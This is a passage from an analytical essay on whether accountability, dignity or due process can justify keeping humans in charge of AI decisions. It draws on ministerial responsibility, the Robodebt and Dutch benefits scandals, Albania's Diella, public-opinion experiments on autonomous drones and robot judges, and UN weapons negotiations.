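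These clauses attribute a computer's decisions to a person, much as *Carltona* attributed officials' decisions to their minister. This gives a claimant somebody to sue and Parliament somebody to question, but it doesn't ensure that this person knows anything about the case. A departmental secretary who is legally treated as having refused a claim will not know why it was refused unless the system kept a record that people can follow. Under the same guidance, provisions for automated decision-making should come with safeguards and transparency rules.

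### American limits on delegation

In the United States, where cabinet members don't sit in Congress, the nearest counterpart to these rules is the limits on delegating power. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow when it delegates authority to them. The limit is loose, and the court has struck down federal statutes under it only in 1935. Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning could usually satisfy this requirement, since humans have to specify what an algorithm should optimise.

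American judges worry more about delegating power outside the government. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a telecommunications subsidy whose funding depends on forecasts by a private company, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission has the final say. Yet under the commission's rules, the forecasts count as approved if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. An AI system could presumably do the company's job on the same terms.

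*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) concerned patent judges whose rulings no senior officer could overturn. The Supreme Court held that the director of the patent office, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, must be able to review those rulings but need not review every one. American judges also mostly avoid asking what an official was thinking. The Court disapproved of such questions in a 1941 case about a cabinet secretary, whereas *Pintarich* depended on one officer's state of mind. American law therefore requires a responsible officer with the power to overrule, and it sets fairly few limits on who or what does the rest of the work.

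### Answering for what nobody decided

Accountability requires someone to answer for a decision, but a minister can do that even when no human made the decision. This is the main difficulty for advocates who base a norm of human authority over AI on accountability. The convention of ministerial responsibility has long covered things the minister never knew about. In 1954, after a scandal over farmland at Crichel Down, the Home Secretary, David Maxwell Fyfe, told the Commons that ministers need not defend wrongful acts by officials if they had not known of the acts and did not approve of them. They still had to tell Parliament what had gone wrong and account for their own stewardship, which a minister could also do when the decision was made by a computer.

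The usual reply is that nobody can fairly answer for what they could not understand or control. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004, and it has been discussed most in the debate on weapons. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, illustrates it with an autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong people. Its programmer could not have foreseen the attack, because nobody can fully predict how such systems behave. The manufacturer is even further removed from the attack, and blaming the weapon is pointless. If killing in war is permissible only when somebody is responsible for it, armies may not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

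Leveringhaus thinks this argument is fairly easy to debunk. Commanders may not know what a weapon will do at a given moment, but they know it may do something unforeseen. If they deploy it anyway, they are responsible for imposing that risk. He adds that states are ultimately accountable. The United States compensated Afghan families after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without permission and murdered civilians, although no commander had ordered or wanted it. He also questions the argument's premise, because on one view what the target has done justifies an attack, whether or not anybody can be held responsible for it.

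His reply about risk also applies well to government. A minister who puts an AI system in charge of benefits can be asked how often it was wrong in tests, what happens to the families it gets wrong, and how quickly someone could turn it off. These are fair questions even if the minister doesn't understand the system's inner workings, just as an employer can fairly be held responsible for a driver's actions without knowing what the driver was thinking.

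However, it covers less than it seems to. Compensation pays what is owed but doesn't explain what happened. A minister may be able to defend an error rate of one in a hundred and still be unable to tell the mother whose case went wrong why it did. The minister can ask an official who makes a mistake to explain it, but if a system makes the mistake and the department can't reconstruct what it did, the minister can only apologise.

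The reply about fairness also proves less than its supporters want, because it shows only that the people who answer need enough understanding and control to give a proper account. A department could meet that demand without a human in each case by keeping good records, testing the system and letting a competent team change or stop it. Putting a human in each case would not meet it if that person had no idea how the system worked.

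### The powerless reviewer

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human in a highly automated system can end up absorbing the blame for its failures, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at a height where they had little practice doing so. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about their errors.

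The same arrangement exists in office work. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, describes the moderators who review posts for social networks. An automated system picks which posts they see, their employer tells them which boxes to tick, and the volume leaves them little time to think. Clyde argues that moderators bear responsibility for decisions they have no power over, and that the executives and engineers who designed the process should answer for it.

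Grafting the human-authority norm onto accountability creates a serious problem, because the simplest way to comply is to hire someone to approve what the machine recommends. That person is then the official decision-maker and can be blamed for mistakes, which leaves the agency's managers safer than before. Laws that require a physician to make the final decision when an insurer refuses treatment run the same risk. An accountability norm would have to apply to the people higher up in the organisation who bought the system, set the targets and decided how many minutes each case gets.

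The reviewer is sometimes at fault. Celantano could have read his letter before it went out, and an official who has the time and authority to check a case but fails to do so deserves some of the criticism. Elish's argument is about people who had no real chance to do better.

### What ministers have answered for

Two scandals over automated government show how ministers answer for such systems in practice. From 2015 Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people on welfare by averaging their annual income across fortnights. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) puts the number of people with wrong or inflated debts at over 450,000. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful.

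No minister resigned over Robodebt. Scott Morrison was social services minister when the cabinet approved the scheme and prime minister by the time it collapsed. In June 2020 he apologised in Parliament for any hurt it had caused. The government repaid more than A$700 million, and a settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In 2023 a royal commission found that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled about whether the scheme needed new legislation. He rejected the finding and stayed in Parliament until he retired the following year.

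Dutch ministers faced greater consequences, at least formally. The tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back their childcare benefits, and it had used a risk-scoring algorithm to choose which applications officials should check. The junior minister in charge, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and in January 2021 Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned. Rutte's party came first in the March election, and he led the next government as well.

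The people responsible were easy to identify in both countries. Ministers and senior officials had approved the schemes, set the rules and ignored warnings, and the computers had largely worked as designed. The forums meant to hold these people to account failed. Australia took years to establish who knew what, and by then most of the ministers had moved on. The Dutch inquiry also criticised parliament, which had passed the harsh law that the tax authority applied. Robodebt might have done less harm if officials had checked each debt, but Dutch officials did review the files that the algorithm selected, and they did not stop the injustice.

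We can learn little from these cases about a system whose behaviour surprises its designers. If a minister had tested such a system carefully and it still went wrong, an inquiry would find no ignored warning. This would leave a responsibility gap, which Robodebt was too crude a scheme to produce.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, Albania's prime minister, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the government's public services website. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). He used the argument from accountability in favour of AI authority, reasoning that Albanians had failed for decades to hold corrupt officials to account and that nobody could bribe an AI.

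The legal documents gave Diella a lesser status than the announcement had. According to the Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025), the president's decree appointing Rama gave him "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. Diella was not on the list of cabinet members. DW reports that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member to be a natural person. Opposition members walked out on 18 September when Rama played a video in which Diella addressed parliament and described itself as constitutional.

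Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that mention the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in the constitution. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected their request by a majority. In the ruling, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court states that using AI cannot change how the constitution allocates public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers.

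The court published its full reasons on 9 November, and Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes from them. The court regards the virtual minister as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. In the court's view, it is a computer program with no legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. Nor does the court consider it a ministry, because it has no staff structure, property or legal responsibility of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

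So Diella has the title of minister but is legally a tool, and Rama answers for it. This gives human authority some support, because the court treated responsibility as something that could not pass to a program. But the ruling did not settle how much work the program may do. The majority mostly explained why the court had no power to review the decrees: the decrees had no general legal effect, the members of parliament were not a party to any dispute between branches of government, and there was no office-holder whose appointment the judges could examine. A government could read the judgment as permission to let software evaluate every tender, provided the prime minister's name is on the result.

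It is also hard to hold Rama to account for Diella while so little is known about it. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that the system had a real role in decisions, and quoted Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, calling it "just a chatbot". IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported in August that the government had not yet fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that built it with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and the investigation continues. If the allegations are true, the people running a minister presented as incorruptible were themselves rigging tenders, and a forum that examined only the software would have missed their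 conduct.

### Budgets and policy

A losing bidder can complain about a procurement decision, but a budget has nobody in that position. Accountability applies to budgets in a way that dignity and due process can't, because legislators, auditors and voters can scrutinise a budget without showing that it singled anybody out. In parliamentary systems, the government answers to the whole legislature for how it taxes and spends, and it normally falls if it loses the vote on its budget. Auditors examine where the money went, and voters judge the result.

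Accountability also comes closer to requiring a human decider here than it does for benefits. Suppose an AI system drafts a city budget that closes a library and keeps a swimming pool open, and a resident asks the mayor why. A mayor defending a benefits system could point to its error rate, but there is no list of correct budgets to test this one against. The mayor has to say why the pool matters more and stand by that in public. A mayor who can say only that the system recommended it gives voters nothing to judge. However good the system is, she can give a real answer only by adopting the reasons as her own, which is most of what deciding means.

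A minister could read out an AI system's reasons for a budget, as politicians already read out what officials write for them, and there would be little to object to if she understood and accepted those reasons. The norm would allow the system to draft the budget but would not allow her to adopt it unexamined. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether she has examined it, although hostile questioning usually helps. The number of decisions also matters, because a cabinet that approved three hundred AI proposals a week could not defend them all, even if each was well argued.

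Better AI systems will also make it politically riskier for ministers to overrule them. A minister who overrules a system with an excellent record and turns out to be wrong will be severely criticised in Parliament, while one who follows it and turns out to be wrong can say that anybody would have done the same. Accountability as it now works would therefore push ministers to defer to the system, even though they are legally in charge. Parliaments could resist this by demanding reasons for agreeing with a system as well as for overruling it, but only if their members understand the subject well enough to judge whether a reason is sound or merely well worded.

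The norm depends on a forum with some power, and many countries lack one. A government that doesn't face free elections can make a minister responsible for every algorithm and still answer to nobody. Even in democracies, defence ministers often refuse to discuss particular strikes. Banks answer to regulators and shareholders, who may care little about one refused loan. Ministerial responsibility is a custom of parliamentary government, so advocates in the United States would have to rely on the limits on delegation instead, which require less of the person at the top.

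## Survey experiments on dignity, hearings, responsibility and accuracy

A graft has to persuade people who have never read Heyns or *Mathews*. For over a decade, researchers have tested how the public reacts to machine decisions, first with polls and then with survey experiments, in which randomly chosen groups read slightly different versions of the same story and then answer the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in their answers is probably due to the difference in the stories.

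Most of these experiments concern armed drones or robot judges, and the main ones took place before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Few people had used AI for much at that point, so they might well answer differently now.

### What people tell pollsters

In December 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Sixty-two per cent opposed them, 21 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. In an earlier poll, which Amnesty International (2019) publicised, two thirds of opponents of such weapons said they would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill", and 54 per cent said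 they would be unaccountable.

These answers favour a graft onto dignity or accountability if taken at face value, but it is easy to agree with a pollster's statement, and such a poll can't show whether people object to the machine or to the weapon. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Michael Horowitz argued about this on the blog Duck of Minerva in 2016. Carpenter had found in 2013 that most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, including most of the military personnel she surveyed. Horowitz repeated a version of her question with added scenarios, and found less opposition when the weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter thought his scenarios favoured the weapons, and criticised the method in *How not to measure the public conscience*. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* that some people oppose autonomous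 weapons simply because they are weapons, and that many have no settled opinion.

Campaigners have a stake in this dispute because they cite polls as evidence of the "public conscience" that the Martens Clause invokes. If conscience means a first reaction, a poll question that leaves out the alternatives measures it fairly well. But a lasting norm has to survive people hearing about those alternatives, which governments that want the weapons will keep raising. A Gallup poll in September 2025 suggests how much this information can matter. Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons by 48 per cent to 39, but their opinions changed when they believed another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

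### Choosing between two drones

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, come closest to testing accuracy, responsibility and dignity against each other. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram in Nigeria. Intelligence pointed to a training camp in a village. The commander could attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses the target, or an autonomous one, whose computer program chooses it. Participants said which drone they preferred, and anyone who answered "neither" then had to pick one.

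The researchers wrote five versions of the story. The control group read only that civilians might die by mistake. Two groups read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and one of these also read that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. The other two groups read that the piloted drone was riskier, modestly so in one version and much riskier in the other.

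Only 7 per cent of the control group chose the autonomous drone. Based on the odds ratios, that share rose to about 13 per cent when participants read that the risks were equal, 60 per cent when the autonomous drone was modestly safer, and 65 per cent when it was much safer. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance.

So a modest gain in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. About a third of participants still preferred the pilot when the machine was much safer. Some probably would have objected however safe the machine was, but others may not have believed the figures.

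The control group's reluctance came partly from expecting the autonomous drone to make more errors. Another 300 Americans received the control version and estimated the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentifying the target at 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. Those who thought the risks were about equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so expected errors can't be the whole explanation.

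Naming accountable officers made no significant difference (odds ratio 1.22, p = 0.48), and repeating this part with more people gave the same result. When the control group explained their choices in their own words, only eight of 216 people mentioned responsibility. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold somebody legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone, but they were no more likely than others to choose the pilot. Many people seem to agree that accountability is a problem when a researcher raises it, as in the Ipsos polls, but not to base their choice on it.

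This is weaker evidence against the accountability graft than it looks. Because the story featured a commander from the start, participants may have assumed that he would answer for the strike whichever drone he used. The experiment also tested whether promising accountability makes people more comfortable with a machine. If the promise had worked, it would have suggested that people are content to let a machine decide as long as an officer answers for it, which would not have helped the case for human authority.

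### Whether people think of dignity

Rosert and Sauer expected dignity to move the public. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka saw the affront to dignity as a feature of every autonomous weapon, whatever the circumstances, so they did not test it experimentally and instead measured how much each participant cared about it. A month after the experiment, they surveyed the same people again, and 836 replied. They asked how far people agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that "only humans should be allowed to kill other humans". They also described a prison system that was considering an autonomous execution machine, and asked whether the machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. Each participant's score for concern about dignity was the average of the three answers, on a scale from 1 to 6.

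In all three regression models, people with higher scores were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. The association was significant at the 5 per cent level when dignity was the only predictor, at the 1 per cent level with controls for demographics and politics, and at the 5 per cent level with further controls for attitudes to robots and drone strikes. It did not remain significant when the sample was weighted to resemble the US population.

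Even without that problem, the correlation would only modestly support the dignity argument. The statement that only humans should kill humans nearly repeats the question about the drones, so part of the correlation comes from the overlap between the two. People may also have remembered their choice from the month before and wanted to be consistent.

The link between dignity and the choice of drone also depended on accuracy. It was no longer significant among participants who had read that the piloted drone was riskier. These groups had only about 170 people each, so the study could have missed a weak effect. Still, the pattern suggests that many people who care about dignity will set it aside if the alternative is more civilian deaths.

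The most awkward finding for advocates is that 71 per cent of the 1,037 people surveyed saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a piloted drone and by an autonomous one. Yet 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing, and these people tended to prefer the pilot. In written answers, some participants in the control group said that killing "needs to be done by human hands" or that computers lack compassion, but none of them used the word "dignity" or complained that the machine treats people as objects.

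Some Americans, then, had a moral objection to machine killing that they did not connect with dignity. An advocate can reply that grafting is meant to create such connections, and that nobody had shown these participants the argument that a machine reduces its target to data. A sceptic would say that campaigners had been making that argument in public for years by 2022, and that most people had reasonably concluded that death by missile is equally undignified whether a person or a machine aims it. The survey can't settle this because it measured people's existing views, not their responses to the argument.

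Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka advise campaigners to combine arguments about immorality with arguments about accidents. This is reasonable for a campaign that expects to win soon but risky over a longer period, because years of telling people to worry about accidents will help persuade them that accidents are what matters.

Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, also find that opponents of autonomous weapons are a mixed group. Moral conviction is common, but some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. The two surveys may be older than the publication date suggests, since a manuscript was already circulating in 2020.

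### A hearing before a robot judge

The main experiments on hearings are in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022). In September 2020, the researchers gave 1,710 American adults a story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the version, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens, asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, or awaits sentence for manslaughter because a teller died of a heart attack while John was robbing a bank. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning, but John always lost. In hearings before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions.

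Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Having an algorithm decide lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.30 and reasoning that people could follow raised it by about the same amount. These effects are small compared with the differences between participants. The algorithm lowered ratings by about 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence, but the differences between these three figures could be due to chance. The study is therefore only weak evidence that people care more about having a human judge when the decision involves blame.

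In March 2021 the authors ran a larger study with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. The algorithm cost 0.58 points this time, and a hearing added 0.29. The regression coefficients in the two studies give these average ratings:

| | First study (2020) | Second study (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, with a hearing | 4.68 | 4.95 |
| Human, no hearing | 4.21 | 4.59 |
| Algorithm, with a hearing | 4.04 | 4.30 |
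| Algorithm, no hearing | 3.91 | 4.08 |

In the first study, a hearing added 0.47 points when the judge was human and 0.13 when it was an algorithm. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so it doesn't establish that people see almost no value in a hearing before a machine. The authors designed the second study largely to check this difference. With three times as many people, a hearing added 0.36 points for the human and 0.23 for the algorithm, and the difference was again not significant. People therefore seem to find some value in a hearing before an algorithm, though possibly less than in one before a human.

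Chen and colleagues conclude that a court could make up for the unpopularity of an algorithm by adding hearings and clearer reasoning, which they call algorithmic offsetting. The effect was limited. In both studies, an algorithm that held a hearing still had a lower average score than a human who didn't. In the second study, an algorithm matched a human judge only when it offered both a hearing and reasoning that people could follow and the human offered neither. When both held hearings, the human scored about 0.64 points higher. That comparison is less relevant where the alternative to a machine that hears everyone is an office too overworked to hold hearings.

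These results give mixed support for grafting the norm onto due process. Participants valued both a hearing and a human judge, but largely as separate benefits. This fits the legal position, in which the right to be heard doesn't by itself require a human. The results don't show whether people would accept a machine hearing as adequate or support a law requiring a human, because the researchers asked about neither.

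The researchers also asked why people rated the algorithm lower. The story described both judges as highly accurate, but participants still expected the algorithm to be less accurate. In the second study, the authors attribute about 29 per cent of the fairness gap to beliefs about accuracy and 27 per cent to beliefs about thoroughness. They attribute only 12 per cent to the belief that the algorithm understood John's perspective less well, and 2 per cent to the belief that he had less chance to put his case. If this is right, most people don't share the theory that a hearing matters because a person listens, and their objection would weaken as machines improve.

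Those percentages warrant caution because they rest on the assumption that nothing else influences both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. The authors call this assumption strong and impossible to verify. Participants also rated fairness before they answered the questions about accuracy and thoroughness, so someone who had just called an algorithm unfair may have rated it as less accurate to be consistent.

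The authors also warn that a government could use hearings to make a procedure look fair without making it so. John's hearing changed nothing, but people still rated the procedure higher.

### Reasons from an office

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany three refusal letters from public offices. One told an Afghan asylum seeker that he could not move to a centre near his sister, another told a mother that there was no bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and the third rejected a student's application for a master's degree. Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the other half saw letters stating that the decision was entirely automated.

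The letters also gave different amounts of explanation. Some gave none, some referred only to "applicable regulations", and some set out the general rule. The fullest applied the rule to the case by giving either the cause of the refusal or what would have changed the result. For instance, the mother might read that the daycare centres she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away.

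People rated the human decisions as fairer in every version, but the gap shrank from at least 0.47 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2 when the letter dealt with the individual case. The smaller gap was still statistically significant for the mother, but not for the asylum seeker or the student. The explanation affected ratings more than whether a human made the decision. An automated refusal that gave its reason scored an estimated 0.6 points higher than an official's refusal with no explanation, and about 0.2 points higher than an official's refusal with the empty phrase.

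A human-authority norm would favor the official's letter in both comparisons, but these participants did not. They seem to have wanted evidence that someone or something had considered the particular case. That is close to what Heyns asks for when he objects to generic treatment, but current AI systems can easily write letters that address the particular case. The ratings also call for caution, because they measure whether people feel fairly treated, and an office can produce that feeling with little effort. The empty phrase raised ratings by 0.3 to 0.4 points while giving people no information.

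### Evidence from other countries

Both the drone experiment and the robot-court studies had only American participants. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes*, note that research on attitudes to drone strikes has concentrated on the United States and that people elsewhere may think differently. This is a serious gap because an international norm needs support from many countries.

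Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka have since worked with Anja Dahlmann on an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* announced the results in February 2026. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference, which answers the suspicion that the Boko Haram story had inflated support. Chinese respondents were more favourable to the weapons than the others. The results suggest that sensitivity to accuracy is not unique to Americans, though the announcement doesn't give the size of any of these effects.

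The broadest recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). In January 2026, Ipsos asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The defence system had the least support in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the seven-point scale only in Britain, where it was just under, at 3.89.

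This is far from the 62 per cent who opposed autonomous weapons in 2020, but the questions are too different for the comparison to show whether opinion changed. In 2020 Ipsos asked about weapons that select and attack targets, and a "defence system" sounds more acceptable. The Chinese figures have the same problem. In the poll that Amnesty International publicised in 2019, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, while in the 2026 survey China and Taiwan were more favourable to military AI than the European countries.

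Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition, by asking whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control and whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. This opposition did not predict attitudes to the six uses taken together, but it did predict lower support for the fully autonomous system (standardised coefficient −0.17). The belief that AI benefits society predicted support for that system much more strongly (0.74). People who object on principle to machines that kill apparently don't extend the objection to AI that recommends targets or jams enemy communications, so advocates can't assume that it will extend to AI decisions about benefits or budgets.

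Contrary to the authors' expectation, people who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military use. The authors suggest that such people may fear falling behind a rival, which would fit the Gallup poll. The survey measured opinion only once, so it can't confirm this. If they are right, campaigners who emphasise AI's dangers could increase support for the weapons they oppose.

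Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. This is some reason to think that results from American samples carry over, at least to the other countries in the survey, which included none in Africa or Latin America.

### An experiment that would compare the norms

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read different norms as the reason for keeping a human in charge. The drone experiment varied risk and responsibility but only measured concern about dignity. The other experiments varied hearings and explanations but didn't present them as arguments. To learn which norm persuades people best, researchers would have to give different people different arguments for the same rule.

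*Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes the experiment closest to this topic. Lushenko and his co-authors surveyed Americans and Israelis, varying how they presented the targets of American drone strikes, in words or in pictures, and whether an operator or a machine made the decision. The paper describes the design but not the results, which should show whether dehumanising language or images change support for a strike, and perhaps whether that depends on who decides. But the experiment doesn't present dignity to participants as a reason for a rule, or compare it with hearings or accountability.

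In a suitable experiment, all participants would read about a proposed law requiring a human to make a certain kind of decision. One group would read a short argument for the law based on dignity, a second group one based on the right to be heard, and a third group one based on accountability, while a control group would read no argument. Half of each group would read that the machine makes as many mistakes as officials do, and the other half that it makes far fewer. Participants would then say how strongly they supported the law, and whether they would settle for a right to have a human review the machine's decision afterwards. The researchers would have to test beforehand that the arguments were equally clear, because differences in support might otherwise reflect how well each argument was written.

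The most useful result would be how much support each argument loses when the machine improves. An argument that starts out popular but loses its support at that point is a poor basis for a lasting norm, while a less popular one whose support holds steady may be a good one. Most people will agree that humans should decide if they see no downside, so it would also help to ask what errors they would accept. Participants could say, for example, how many extra families in 10,000 they would allow officials to cut off wrongly to keep the decision in human hands.

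The experiment would need about 800 people per group to have a good chance of detecting a quarter-point difference between two arguments, if answers about the law varied as much as fairness ratings did in the second robot-court study. Those ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, judging by the published standard errors. Detecting whether the gap between two arguments changes by a quarter point when the machine improves would take about 1,600 people for each combination of argument and accuracy, or nearly 13,000 in total. Researchers could save money by asking each person about a benefit payment, an air strike and a city budget, much as Henning and Langenbach showed each participant three letters.

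The budget would be the most valuable of these, because the existing experiments don't cover collective decisions. They also don't test ministerial responsibility, or accountability in any civilian setting. The only evidence that the public is indifferent to accountability therefore comes from one sentence about officers in one story about a drone, and we shouldn't make much of it.

### From survey answers to a norm among states

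All of these participants reacted to invented cases. Nobody lost a benefit or had to answer for a civilian's death, and people who are calm about a fictional algorithm may be furious about a real one that stops their own payments. Participants were also given the machine's error rate as a fact, whereas in real disputes people argue about the error rate and may not believe a government that says its system is safer than its officials. The drone experiment probably overstates how quickly opinion would change in practice, though not necessarily how far it would change once people trusted the figures.

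Public opinion, even perfectly measured, does not amount to a norm. Finnemore and Sikkink define their tipping point by the number of states that adopt a norm, and diplomats can ignore a poll more easily than a treaty. In the poll Amnesty International publicised, 52 per cent of Americans and 59 per cent of Russians opposed autonomous weapons, but neither government supported a ban. Amnesty fairly complained that the states blocking a ban were "totally out of step with public opinion", but it was also admitting that public opinion had not moved them. Few voters choose a government for its position on autonomous weapons, so a defence ministry that feels strongly may have more influence than a large majority that does not.

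Public opinion probably matters more for decisions about identified people, since an office needs claimants to cooperate. Chen and colleagues point to research showing that people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. A government that automates its benefits office in a way its citizens consider unfair may therefore face more appeals and non-compliance. It could reduce both by bringing humans back, but these experiments suggest that hearings and individual reasons would make up much of the difference in perceived fairness, and they are likely to be cheaper.

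If Acharya is right that norms take hold through local officials and lawyers, researchers should ask those officials and lawyers the same questions. A diplomat may care about consistency with earlier treaties, and a judge about being able to review the reasons for a decision. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka acknowledge that political elites and soldiers may think quite differently from the general public. An accountability argument that fails to persuade most survey participants could still persuade a parliamentary committee, whose members have a direct interest in having someone to question.

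## What governments and organisations have put in texts and votes

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments have written the laws of war and accountability into the texts far more readily than dignity. Diplomats seldom answer surveys about norms, but the drafts they negotiate over years show which reasons for human control governments could agree on, and their votes show how much they were willing to commit to. It is much harder to tell whether writing down a reason changed any government's position.

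### The first years of the weapons talks

In May 2013 Heyns presented his report on autonomous weapons to the UN Human Rights Council, which regularly discusses the right to life and human dignity. That November governments took up the issue under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and most of the negotiating has happened there since. The convention's full title refers to weapons "deemed to be excessively injurious or to have indiscriminate effects", so its delegates start from harm to civilians and needless suffering among soldiers. By choosing this forum, governments largely chose which established norm they would build on.

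Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and many delegations were using it by the first expert meeting in May 2014. The phrase doesn't specify why humans should keep control, which was probably part of its appeal. It could be supported by delegates who worried about civilians, by the Holy See, which spoke about dignity, and by lawyers who wondered whom a court would try for a machine's war crime. The United States preferred the wording of a 2012 Pentagon directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves the armed forces considerable room to decide what is appropriate.

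The parties set up a formal body in 2016, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). It agreed on ten guiding principles in August 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. None mentions dignity. The accompanying text says only that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide the work.

Accountability did far better. The governments affirmed in one principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This makes accountability the reason for the human role, whereas most official texts only mention the two ideas near each other. But the principle only keeps humans responsible for a decision, and people can be responsible for decisions they did not make, as ministers have long been.

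Another principle invites governments to consider how the same technology could help armies comply with the laws of war. Opponents of a ban had therefore put their argument into the agreed text, and they based it on the same established norm as the campaigners who wanted to protect civilians.

### What the negotiators kept and cut

In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft the elements of an "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be a treaty. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised after each round. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes the November 2024 version, which treated human control and judgement as essential and would have prohibited using these weapons without them.

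A year later, that prohibition was gone. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the campaigners' phrase and the Pentagon's. According to this draft, humans are needed to ensure that the weapons comply with international law, particularly the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. That reason would no longer apply if a weapon could comply as reliably without human judgement.

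The draft treats accountability differently from human judgement and control. It repeats that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, which would be true even of a perfectly accurate weapon. It also says that states "must" ensure individual accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command, but only that they "should" ensure human judgement and control. According to the United Nations transcript of a later session, Peru's delegate described the provisions on accountability and the chain of command as major achievements.

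The word "dignity" doesn't appear in the December draft. The draft comes closest in a version of the Martens Clause, with its principles of humanity and public conscience, and in a request that states ensure "due regard for ethical considerations". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that the chair's revisions included separating legal obligations from ethical ones. This separation probably made the ethical ones easier to remove.

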